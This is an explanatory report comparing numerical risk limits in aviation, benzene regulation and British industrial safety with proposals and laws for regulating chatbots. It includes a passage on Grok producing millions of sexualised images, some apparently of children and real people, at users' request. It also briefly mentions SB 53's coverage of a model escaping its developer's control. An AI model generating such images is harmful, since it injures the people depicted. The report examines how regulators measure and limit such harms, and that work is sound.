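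This calculation is valid only if the failures are independent. If one in every 100 failures of a unit had a cause that disabled all three, such as a fire, the aircraft would lose all of them once in 100,000 hours, 10,000 times as often as the limit allows. The FAA therefore expects manufacturers to search for common causes. It also forbids designs in which any single failure would be catastrophic, with very narrow exceptions, even if the manufacturer calculates that the failure is rare enough. And a calculated probability of one in a billion isn't enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen.

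The calculation doesn't cover software errors or human error. The JAA says its method doesn't directly apply to software because it isn't feasible to assess the number or kind of errors that remain after testing. The FAA adds that complex systems may have too many possible states to test exhaustively. Both regulators therefore rely on checks of how the manufacturer developed the system, and the FAA wants these to be more rigorous where a malfunction would do more harm. The FAA also doesn't consider it feasible to calculate how likely a crew is to make a mistake, so specialists judge whether pilots would notice a warning and have time to respond.

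### A flat accident rate and a forecast of weekly crashes

The one-in-a-billion limit governs the design of new aircraft. In the 1990s, regulators and airlines faced a different problem because traffic kept growing while the overall accident rate was no longer falling. The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security's *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997) put the American rate at 0.3 fatal accidents per million departures. The rate had fallen dramatically between 1950 and 1970, then stayed low and flat for the next two decades.

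Boeing forecast that, unless the worldwide accident rate fell, an airliner would crash somewhere almost every week by 2015. David Hinson, a former head of the FAA, gave a similar warning, based on a rate of about one accident per million departures (Norris, writing for FlightGlobal). At that rate, about 52 million departures a year would lead to an average of one crash a week.

If the accident rate stayed the same, someone who took ten flights a year would face the same risk in 2015 as in 1995, even with the forecast increase in accidents. The Christian Science Monitor's *Airlines Seek to Boost Safety for World's Skies* (1996) correctly quoted that accidents would increase "even at a flat rate", but then blurred the distinction by telling readers that the rate itself was likely to rise as departures increased.

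The airline industry worried about the number of accidents because passengers would notice it. In 1991, the Los Angeles Times' *Are We Destined to Die in the Air?* described a forecast of a major accident every two or three weeks by 2005, and argued that airlines could not survive such a record even if the accident rate fell. FlightGlobal reported a warning from Pierre Jeanniot, who led the airlines' trade association IATA, that with traffic growing 6–7% a year, the number of accidents could frighten passengers within ten years even if the rate did not change. At a constant rate, ten years of such growth would nearly double the number of accidents.

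After two crashes in 1996 killed 340 people, the US Secretary of Transportation declared a goal of zero accidents. A White House commission considered a rate target more realistic, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2007), and called for the rate of fatal accidents to fall by 80% within ten years. The United States had averaged six fatal commercial accidents a year in 1994–96. The GAO calculated that it could have nine a year by 2007 if the rate stayed the same, or about two if the rate fell by 80%.

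The target for private flying and other general aviation was instead a count of no more than 350 fatal accidents in 2007. The GAO complained that this was too easy, because there had been only 354 in 1999. The FAA expected general aviation flying hours to grow by nearly 19%, so meeting the target would still require the accident rate to fall by about 17%, far less than the 80% expected of airlines. A count target becomes harder to meet when flying hours grow and easier when they shrink, even if the accident rate stays the same.

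Fatal crashes fell by 65% in the decade to 2007, which missed the target but was enough to prevent the forecast from coming true. Accident rates have continued to fall since. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* reports that the fatal accident rate fell by 60% over the past two decades while departures rose by more than 20%. These figures imply that the number of fatal accidents roughly halved.

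### Benzene: a cap on cases or a cap on individual risk

Aviation regulators could count crashes, but the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to regulate benzene, whose harm it could only estimate. Benzene is used to make plastics, nylon and synthetic rubber. It can cause leukaemia, and factories release some of it into the air. Nobody can tell which people living around a factory developed cancer because of its benzene, so the EPA estimated how much benzene residents breathed in and combined this with the leukaemia rates of workers who had breathed in much more.

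In 1987, a court ruled that the EPA must set limits on such pollutants in two steps. It first had to decide what risk was acceptable on health grounds alone. It could then consider cost and technical feasibility when deciding how much further to reduce the risk. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1988) proposed four ways to decide what risk was acceptable.

| Option | Acceptable risk | Main weakness |
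|---|---|---|
| A | Judged case by case, preferably no more than 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person | Decisions could look inconsistent |
| B | No more than one cancer case a year from each type of source | A few people could face a very high risk |
| C | No more than 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person | Ignores how many people are exposed |
| D | No more than 1 in a million for the most exposed person | As for C, and would force some plants to close |

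Each individual risk here is a person's lifetime chance of developing cancer if they breathe the highest estimated concentration continuously for 70 years.

Option B was a limit on the count, and options C and D were limits on a rate. The EPA converted one into the other with a simple formula:

**Cancer cases a year = people exposed × average lifetime risk ÷ 70**

Suppose 100 people live beside a factory and each has a 1 in 100 chance of getting cancer from it over 70 years. The factory would cause about one case in that time, so it would easily meet option B's cap despite the very high risk to each neighbour. By contrast, some 200 million Americans lived within 50 kilometres of a coal-fired boiler, and each had a less than one in a million chance of getting cancer from its radioactive emissions. A risk of exactly one in a million would cause nearly three cases a year among them. The EPA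 estimated more than one case a year from these boilers, so they would have failed option B even though the risk to each person was small.

The EPA presented arguments for both approaches. Supporters of a cap on individual risk held that nobody should face a high risk, and that it is unfair if the risk a person must accept depends on how many others share it. Supporters of a cap on cases held that the total best reflects the effect on public health. The total is also easier to estimate accurately, because errors in different people's estimated exposure tend to cancel out, whereas the maximum risk depends on the air at a single spot. But the total depends on how officials group the sources. If they split one type of factory into two, each would get its own allowance of one case a year.

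### Why the EPA rejected a single number

The public comments showed no support for option B. Industry mostly preferred the flexibility of option A, while many citizens, state agencies and campaigners wanted option D. In EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989), the final rule, the agency combined parts of all four:

1. It would generally presume a risk acceptable if the most exposed person's lifetime risk was no higher than about 1 in 10,000. It would then check this against the number of people at each level of risk, the total number of cases, the strength of the evidence and the uncertainty of the estimates.
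2. It would then try to bring as many people as possible below a risk of about one in a million, taking cost and feasibility into account.

The EPA concluded that it couldn't use any single measure to judge whether a risk was acceptable. The maximum individual risk doesn't show how many people are exposed, and the number of cases doesn't show whether a few people bear most of the risk. Two chemicals can also have the same estimated risk even though one is known to cause cancer in humans and the other has caused it only in some animal tests.

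The rule's effect is clearest for plants that recover chemicals while turning coal into coke for steelmaking. The EPA estimated that, without new standards, the most exposed person would have a lifetime cancer risk of 7 in 1,000 and these plants would cause about two cases a year. Its estimates with the standards in place were as follows.

| Individual lifetime risk | People | Estimated cancer cases |
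|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 | About 100 | One in 5,000 years |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 | About 300,000 | One in 100 years |
| Below 1 in a million | About 70 million | One in 25 years |

About 80% of the remaining cases would be among people whose individual risk was below one in a million, because there were so many of them. The 100 people at greatest risk would account for less than 1% of cases. A regulator would have almost no reason to protect those 100 people if it considered only the number of cases, but it would ignore nearly all the cancers if it considered only the maximum risk.

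The most exposed person's risk was still up to 2 in 10,000, twice the benchmark. The EPA accepted this because it believed it had overestimated the plants' emissions. It also rejected stricter controls, which would not have reduced the maximum risk. They would have cost $6 million a year and prevented about one cancer case every 50 years, or some $300 million per case.

The EPA used road deaths to show how much a maximum risk can differ from an average one. Americans had an average lifetime risk of about 5 in 1,000 of dying in a road accident, which means about 150 deaths a year in a city of 2 million people. If pollution from a typical factory in that city posed the same lifetime risk to its *most exposed* neighbour, it would cause about one death in 20 years, and road accidents would kill 3,000 times as many people.

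### Three regions of risk in Britain

The EPA's rule has a benchmark and a goal with room for judgement between them. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses a similar structure for industrial plants and workplaces. HSE set out the approach for nuclear power stations, and its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* later extended it to other industries. The approach divides risks into three regions according to a person's chance of being killed in a year.

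| Region | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |
| Tolerable if as low as reasonably practicable | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million |

Workers have a higher limit, partly because they benefit from the job and have some control over its dangers. The figures are guidelines, and HSE says it doesn't apply exactly the same limits to every industry, since people accept some hazards more readily than others.

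The British limit for the public and the EPA's benchmark are both "1 in 10,000", but the British figure is for one year and the EPA's is for a lifetime. Someone who lived with a risk at the British limit for 70 years would have about a 1 in 140 chance of being killed. Spread evenly over 70 years, the EPA's benchmark is about 1 in 700,000 a year, which is near the bottom of HSE's middle region. The EPA's figure also covers cancers that people survive. A company could make its product look 70 times as safe by comparing its yearly risk with a limit meant for a lifetime.

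Applying the limits to each hazard separately also misuses them. A worker who faces ten hazards, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing them in a year, has a total risk of about 1 in 200, five times the upper limit. Aviation regulators avoided this problem by dividing their total among 100 failure conditions. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, criticise how companies use such targets.

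A risk in the middle region is tolerable only if the company has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. British courts have interpreted this to mean that a company must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. HSE's *HID's Approach to 'As Low As Reasonably Practicable' (ALARP) Decisions* (2025) tells inspectors how to make these judgements case by case.

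Suppose an accident at a plant would kill five people and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. A new valve would halve that chance for 20 years, preventing 0.05 deaths on average. If we value preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is worth £100,000. The company should clearly install the valve if it costs £50,000, and probably should at £150,000, because it can refuse only if the cost is *grossly* disproportionate to the benefit. At £5 million it could reasonably refuse. HSE has set no fixed ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, so costs between £150,000 and £5 million are open to argument.

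The airlines' 80% target shows how quickly the cost of reducing risk can rise. Defense Daily's *Safety seen as central to avoiding the rocky shoals of financial disaster* reported that 46 safety measures could cut the fatal accident rate by 73% for about $500 million, and would save the industry $620 million a year. The full set of 84 measures would reach 80%, but would cost about $5 billion. The last seven percentage points would cost nine times as much as the first 73. Under a fixed target they are all equally necessary, whereas under the British test regulators consider whether each further measure is worth its cost.

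### Plotting accidents against deaths

Limits on individual risk don't distinguish between a plant that kills one person at a time and a plant that might kill hundreds at once. To show the difference, analysts draw an FN curve. For each number of deaths, N, the curve shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least that many people.

HSE's guideline is that an accident that kills 50 or more people should happen no more than once in 5,000 years. Analysts often extend this point into a line by letting the frequency fall in proportion as the number of deaths rises:

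**F × N = 0.01**

Under this limit, an accident that kills ten or more people could happen at most once in 1,000 years, and one that kills 100 or more at most once in 10,000 years. An imaginary plant with three possible accidents would meet this limit.

| Plant A's accidents | Deaths | Frequency | Frequency of accidents at least this deadly | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 2 | 1 in 500 years | 1 in 430 years | 1 in 200 years |
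| Fire | 20 | 1 in 4,000 years | 1 in 2,900 years | 1 in 2,000 years |
| Explosion | 100 | 1 in 11,000 years | 1 in 11,000 years | 1 in 10,000 years |

Suppose plant B could have only one kind of accident, an explosion that would kill 100 people once in 9,000 years. That is more often than the limit allows for 100 deaths, so a regulator who followed the line would reject plant B and accept plant A, even though plant A would kill more people on average, 1.8 a century compared with 1.1 for plant B.

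Evans and Verlander made this kind of criticism in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (1997). A plant fails if its curve crosses the line at any point, however safe it is everywhere else, so the line can lead to inconsistent and unreasonable decisions. They recommended adding up the expected harm across all possible accidents, with extra weight for the deadliest if society particularly wants to avoid them. With enough extra weight, plant A could still be the better choice, but the regulator would have to state the weight and apply it consistently.

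Their argument is a convincing case against using the line as a pass mark. The curve itself is still useful because it distinguishes a plant with frequent small accidents from one with a rare disaster, though both could average 1.8 deaths a century. As with the EPA's cap on cases, whether a site falls below the line depends on what officials count as one plant. Two neighbouring plants might each fall just below the line but together exceed it.

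### What regulators would need for chatbots

The three regimes had four kinds of information to work with, although no regulator had all of them in full.

| | Aircraft | Benzene | Industrial plants | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A defined failure | Effect on the aircraft | A case of cancer | A death | Only for some harms |
| Known exposure | Flight hours | People living near each source, and estimated concentrations | Workers and neighbours | Known to companies, mostly unpublished |
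| Severity classes | Five | Few, because the rule focused on cancer | Number of deaths | Some in medical tests, none in general use |
| Accident records | Investigations of crashes | Leukaemia among workers | Past accidents and failures of equipment | Incomplete, and rarely linked to use |

Exposure is the easiest missing figure to obtain, because AI companies record every query. OpenAI has published its total number of messages and estimates of how many users show signs of a mental health crisis. A regulator would need similar figures for each risky kind of use, since a limit on medical errors per query is of little use without knowing how many queries are about emergencies.

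Failure is harder to define for a chatbot than for an aircraft. Everyone can agree that an aircraft has crashed, but clinicians often disagreed about whether ChatGPT had replied well to people in distress. Researchers could reduce such disagreement by choosing narrow failures, such as telling someone with a severe asthma attack to wait until the next day for care, but they would need a long list because people can ask a chatbot about anything. Aviation regulators could assume 100 catastrophic failure conditions because an aircraft has a limited number of functions.

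Accident records are the weakest part, because databases of AI incidents mostly collect what journalists notice, and it is often unclear whether a chatbot caused the harm. The benzene rule shows that a regulator can set a limit without counting victims if it knows how exposure leads to harm. For chatbots, that would mean measuring how often people act on each kind of error and what happens to them when they do. Bean and colleagues' experiment with medical scenarios measured only part of this.

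Some proposals for regulating AI would require an aviation-style calculation, which for a medical chatbot would depend heavily on the missing figures. Suppose that existing sources of health advice lead to severe harm once in every 100,000 questions, and that a regulator allows the chatbot a tenth of that rate, divided equally among 100 kinds of failure. Each kind could then cause severe harm once in 100 million questions. If the chatbot answered 10 million health questions a day, all 100 kinds together could severely harm ten people a day.

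Those limits apply to harm, but a company can test only the chatbot's answers. If one dangerous answer in 60 led to an injury, as in the invented example in the section on medical advice, the limit would allow each kind of dangerous answer at most about once in 1.7 million questions. To confirm that rate for just one kind, the company would need about 5 million realistic tests with no dangerous answer of that kind. If people acted on more of the dangerous answers than the regulator assumed, the chatbot could pass every test and still do too much harm.

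Engineers can sometimes avoid such enormous tests by calculating an aircraft's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. A language model has no separate parts with known failure rates. Regulators could instead check how a company developed its model, as they do with aircraft software. But the FAA expects developers of complex aircraft systems to list everything the system must do and verify that the design does it, and nobody could write such a list for a general-purpose chatbot.

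A regulator would also have to choose between limiting each person's risk and limiting the total number of people harmed. The imaginary chatbot from the first section had a one-in-a-million chance of seriously harming each of its 700 million users in a year. If the harm were death, each user's risk would be at the edge of HSE's broadly acceptable region. But the chatbot would cause about 700 deaths a year, while the cap that the EPA considered allowed one cancer case a year. If 700 companies each ran a copy of the chatbot for a million users, each copy would cause about one death a year and meet that cap, but the total would still be about 700 deaths.

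An FN curve would raise another problem, because it depends on what counts as one accident. If a single flaw in a chatbot led to 700 deaths in 700 homes, the curve could show one accident with 700 deaths or 700 accidents with one death each.

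## AI laws and proposals: what triggers action and what error rate is allowed

No major AI law sets a maximum error rate like the limits for aircraft. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) compared the rules of the European Union, China and the United States and found that none of them defines acceptable risk as a number. Instead, a rule may apply because a system has many users, took a lot of computing power to train, or was involved in a single very serious incident.

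### Rules that depend on reach

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, can also add models below that threshold. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a site that reproduces the law, the Commission must then consider criteria including the model's capabilities and its number of registered end-users. It must presume a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. The Act gives no equivalent figure for ordinary users.

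The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) ties some duties more directly to the number of users. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, must assess the risks they pose to society, reduce them and submit to independent audits. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, more than twice the threshold. But these duties begin only after the European Commission designates a service, and in early 2026 it was still considering whether to designate ChatGPT.

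X, which includes Grok, and Google Search, which includes AI Overviews, already have that status. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, makes the Commission responsible for supervising AI systems built into services with that status. It cites the services' reach and their potential to cause "complex and large societal harms".

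User numbers measure how many people are exposed to a system, not how often it makes errors. They are a sensible way to choose which companies to examine, because a regulator can count users before anyone has measured an error rate, and each extra user adds to the population risk. But thresholds based on user numbers do little to protect people from a dangerous product that has few users.

### One death, or more than 50

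Other duties depend on actual harm. Under the AI Act, a "serious incident" is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or to serious harm to health, property or the environment, according to *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*. The term also covers serious disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Companies that provide high-risk systems must report "any serious incident", as DATUREX's *Art. 73 AI Act* shows. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* describes a separate duty to report serious incidents for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

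A single death is therefore enough to trigger a report, however many people used the system safely. In the first section's examples, the chatbot with 700 million users would lead to about 700 reports a year and the niche product with 10,000 users to only ten, although the niche product was far more dangerous to each user. To compare the risk to each user, a regulator would also need to know how many people used each product.

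DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of its terms vague or undefined, which industry has criticised. The word "indirectly" in the definition is especially hard to apply to a chatbot, because it may be impossible to tell whether a conversation contributed to a suicide.

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, sets a much higher threshold. It requires large AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which it defines as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also happen in one of a few ways, such as the model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. If a chatbot gave fatal medical advice to 700 people in separate homes, their deaths would probably not meet this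 definition.

SB 53 gives numbers for severity but not for probability, so a "material" risk could mean a yearly chance of one in 100 or one in 100,000. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that companies can be fined up to $1 million for violating their own plans, but that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

### Accuracy duties without a number

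The AI Act comes closest to regulating error rates in its rules for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and policing. The European Commission's *Article 15* page says these systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", and their instructions must state that level and how the company measured it. The Commission's *Recital 74* page says the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art. The July amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 for most uses, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

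A stated accuracy level can still mislead. Suppose 100 of 10,000 job applicants are suitable. A hiring tool that rejected everyone would be 99% accurate, yet wrong about every suitable applicant. The rule also doesn't explicitly require higher accuracy from a tool that screens 10 million people than from one that screens 100.

The word "appropriate" in the EU AI Act could require stronger safeguards for systems with more users. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* interprets the Act's duties using the "reasonably practicable" test from safety regulation. Improving software often costs about the same however many people use it, while the benefit grows with every user. A safeguard that would be unreasonably expensive for 1,000 users may therefore be easy to justify for 100 million.

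Companies that make general-purpose models can follow an EU code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The code requires developers to decide whether risks are acceptable and to leave a safety margin for weak tests, failing safeguards and later improvements in the model, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). But developers can express a risk as a range of probabilities and financial losses or just as "moderate". Outsiders can't easily compare two companies' risk estimates if one uses numbers and the other uses words.

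The table summarises what each rule depends on.

| Rule | What it depends on | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, systemic risk | Computing power, or criteria that include user numbers | Size and reach |
| DSA, largest services | 45 million monthly users in the EU | Exposure |
| AI Act, incident reports | One death or other serious harm | A single event |
| SB 53, catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Severity |
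| AI Act, high-risk systems | "Appropriate" accuracy | A rate, with no fixed limit |

### The Grok images

Regulators' response to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, shows that a low error rate might matter little in practice. In late December 2025, the social network X added a feature that let people edit images with Grok, and users began asking it to undress people in photographs.

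The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It based this on a random sample of 20,000 images out of 4.6 million. The New York Times estimated that 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days were sexualised images of women.

These totals imply that 41% to 65% of the images were sexualised, which is a high rate. But X could have made the rate look low by dividing by all posts on the platform instead. If people published 500 million posts a day on X, 3 million sexualised images in 11 days would be one for every 1,800 posts. The images that appeared to show children would be one for every 240,000 posts.

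Neither total is a count of illegal images, because the Center included images of people in underwear or swimwear. It also didn't examine what users had asked for, so it couldn't tell how many images showed real people who hadn't consented. The estimate for children is less precise than the overall total because it rests on only about 100 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives that estimate a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

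Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok around 10 January 2026, and Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X on 12 January. All three acted before either estimate came out. California's attorney general also opened an investigation, and on 26 January the European Commission opened one under the DSA. Meanwhile, X limited image editing to paying users and then announced that it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothing.

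Ofcom and the Commission were investigating whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks, which a company can fail to do whatever its error rate. Each sexual abuse image of a child is also illegal, so millions of harmless pictures are no defence for making one. The harmless pictures also don't help the person shown in a harmful one, whereas a medical chatbot's correct answers may prevent some of the harm that other sources of advice would have done.

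The July amendment to the AI Act responded to this type of abuse, although it doesn't name Grok. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned companies from offering AI systems designed to make sexual abuse images of children or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers other systems if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the company lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

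A low error rate might help a company show that its safeguards are adequate, but the ban sets no rate below which a system is automatically legal. A system with a low average error rate could also have a failure that people can reproduce. If one request in a million produced a banned image, but a particular wording worked every time, anyone who learned that wording could make as many as they liked. The company must also correct misuse that it sees or that people report, so a few known cases can require action.

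The ban is narrower than the definition behind the 3 million estimate. It excludes realistic pictures of partly dressed people if their intimate parts are covered and they aren't engaged in sexual activity. Many of the Grok images would therefore probably fall outside it.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiries

American consumer protection officials also seem to be focusing on incidents. In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The reported demands don't mention an error rate that either company exceeded.

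Error rates could still become relevant, because the FTC is acting against unfair or deceptive practices. If a company advertised one serious error per million queries and knew that the true figure was ten, it could be deceiving customers even if that rate were better than the alternatives.

### A limit set by an authority and checked by a test

Levy and Perl propose that regulators set a numerical limit before a company releases an AI system. Their method has two stages:

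1. A public authority chooses the highest acceptable probability of failure, and specifies the range of conditions in which the system must meet it. Levy and Perl compare this with setting a speed limit, since it means openly accepting that some harm will remain.
2. The company or an independent tester estimates the failure rate under those conditions. The system passes only if the upper bound on this estimate is within the limit.

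When the stages are separate, the authority must decide how much harm is acceptable before it sees the results, so a company can't choose a threshold that its product happens to meet. Anyone can also repeat the test, because it doesn't require access to the system's internal workings.

Levy and Perl illustrate the second stage with a car's emergency braking system. A tester takes images in which the system correctly detects a pedestrian and makes many slightly altered versions of each, for example with glare or a scratched lens. For each version, the tester records the system's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, or can be transformed to follow one, the curve gives the probability of a wrong answer for that image. The tester then averages the probabilities across images and adds a margin for sampling error.

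Their example uses aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. The margin for sampling error comes from a formula called Hoeffding's inequality. If the measured failure rate is close to zero, the number of images needed is roughly:

**n = ln(1/α) ÷ (2t²)**

Here *t* is the limit, and α is the accepted chance that the true rate is above the calculated bound. With a limit of one in a billion and an α of 1%, *n* is about 2.3 billion billion. Testing that many images at a million a second would take about 73,000 years. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formula is very cautious, and they present the braking system as an outline of the method, not as a certified vehicle.

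The example also compares a failure probability per altered image with a limit per hour. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, and one missed image might not prevent the car from braking. For a meaningful comparison, the tester would need to express both figures per image or both per hour.

### Objections to a numerical limit

Chatbots are harder to test this way than braking systems. Levy and Perl report that language models' scores often don't follow a bell curve when testers add typing errors, so the method can't give a formal guarantee. In one such test its estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true values, but that margin, 1.7 in 1,000, is far too large to confirm a limit of one in a million.

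A certificate also covers only the range of conditions the authority specified, but people can ask a chatbot about anything. The method leaves out deliberate attacks too. Grok's users asked for the harmful images, so a certificate based on random variations of ordinary requests would have offered little protection.

Deciding what counts as a failure is also difficult. Clinicians, for example, often disagreed about ChatGPT's replies to people in distress. Even if graders disagreed about just one answer in 1,000, a million answers would include 1,000 disputed ones, while a limit of one failure in a million would allow only one failure. Narrower definitions would help, but each would cover fewer of the ways a chatbot can do harm.

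Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that estimates for rare or new catastrophes may give a very broad range of probabilities instead of a clear threshold. They still recommend setting "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety. This advice seems right where the possible harm is severe, because a company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk even if it never states a number.

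### Asking developers to state their risk tolerance

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) call on AI developers to state how much risk they will accept. The researchers would prefer regulators to set this limit through a democratic process, but want companies to publish one in the meantime. They say the limit should combine probability and severity over a period of time, such as no more than a 10% chance per year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

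Stelling and colleagues reviewed 12 developers' safety plans and found that none stated a risk tolerance in terms of both probability and severity. xAI's plan referred to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks. OpenAI's plan counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or caused economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Neither plan gave an acceptable probability, so a reader couldn't tell whether either company would release a model with a one-in-ten chance of causing such harm.

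Campos and colleagues would turn a yearly risk tolerance into limits that a company can test. One set of measurements would track how dangerous the model is, and another how well the safeguards work. In an invented example, 10,000 people a year try to use a model for an attack, and each person who gets past the safeguards has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster. To keep the yearly chance of a disaster to about 1%, the safeguards must fail in no more than 1% of attempts. If the next model doubles that one-in-10,000 chance, or twice as many people try, the limit falls to 0.5%. Stelling and colleagues found no company with a numerical limit of this kind on how often its safeguards could fail.

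Some companies instead compare a new model's risk with that of an earlier model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the total risk can then grow unnoticed, because the baseline keeps moving. If a standard allowed each new model to be 10% riskier than the last, ten releases could make the risk about 2.6 times as high.

### A limit that tightens with use

A fixed error rate allows more harm as a system becomes more popular. A cap on the number of errors has the opposite effect, because the company must become more reliable as use grows:

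**Highest allowed error rate = errors allowed a year ÷ queries a year**

The table compares a fixed rate of one severe error in 10 million queries with a cap of 100 severe errors a year.

| Queries a year | Errors allowed by the fixed rate | Error rate allowed by the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 100 | 1 in 10 million |
| 10 billion | 1,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 100 billion | 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
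| 1 trillion | 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion |

The two limits are identical at a billion queries a year. At a trillion, which is close to ChatGPT's volume in mid-2025, the cap is 1,000 times as strict as the other limit. By the rule of three, a company would need to run 30 billion realistic tests without a severe error to show before release that it would meet the cap at that volume.

A regulator could instead count errors after release, but chance would affect the result. Under a cap of 100 errors a year, a company that averaged 100 independent errors would exceed the cap nearly half the time. To have a 95% chance of complying, it would need to keep its average to about 85. It would need a larger margin if one flaw could cause many errors at once. The company could also comply more easily by looking less hard for its own errors, so the regulator would need an independent way to find them.

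A cap on severe errors can also block a system that reduces harm. Suppose a chatbot makes one severe error in 10 million queries, and the sources it replaces make one in a million. At a trillion queries a year, the chatbot would make 100,000 severe errors, 900,000 fewer than the other sources would have made. It would still exceed a cap of 100 a year by a factor of 1,000.

One compromise is to let the number of allowed errors grow more slowly than use. If it grew with the square root of the number of queries, 1,000 times as many queries would allow about 32 times as many errors. The limit would then be about 3,200 severe errors in a trillion queries, or one in 316 million. The chatbot in this example would still exceed it. A regulator could treat exceeding the limit as a reason to investigate, then compare the chatbot with the sources it replaces before deciding whether to restrict it.
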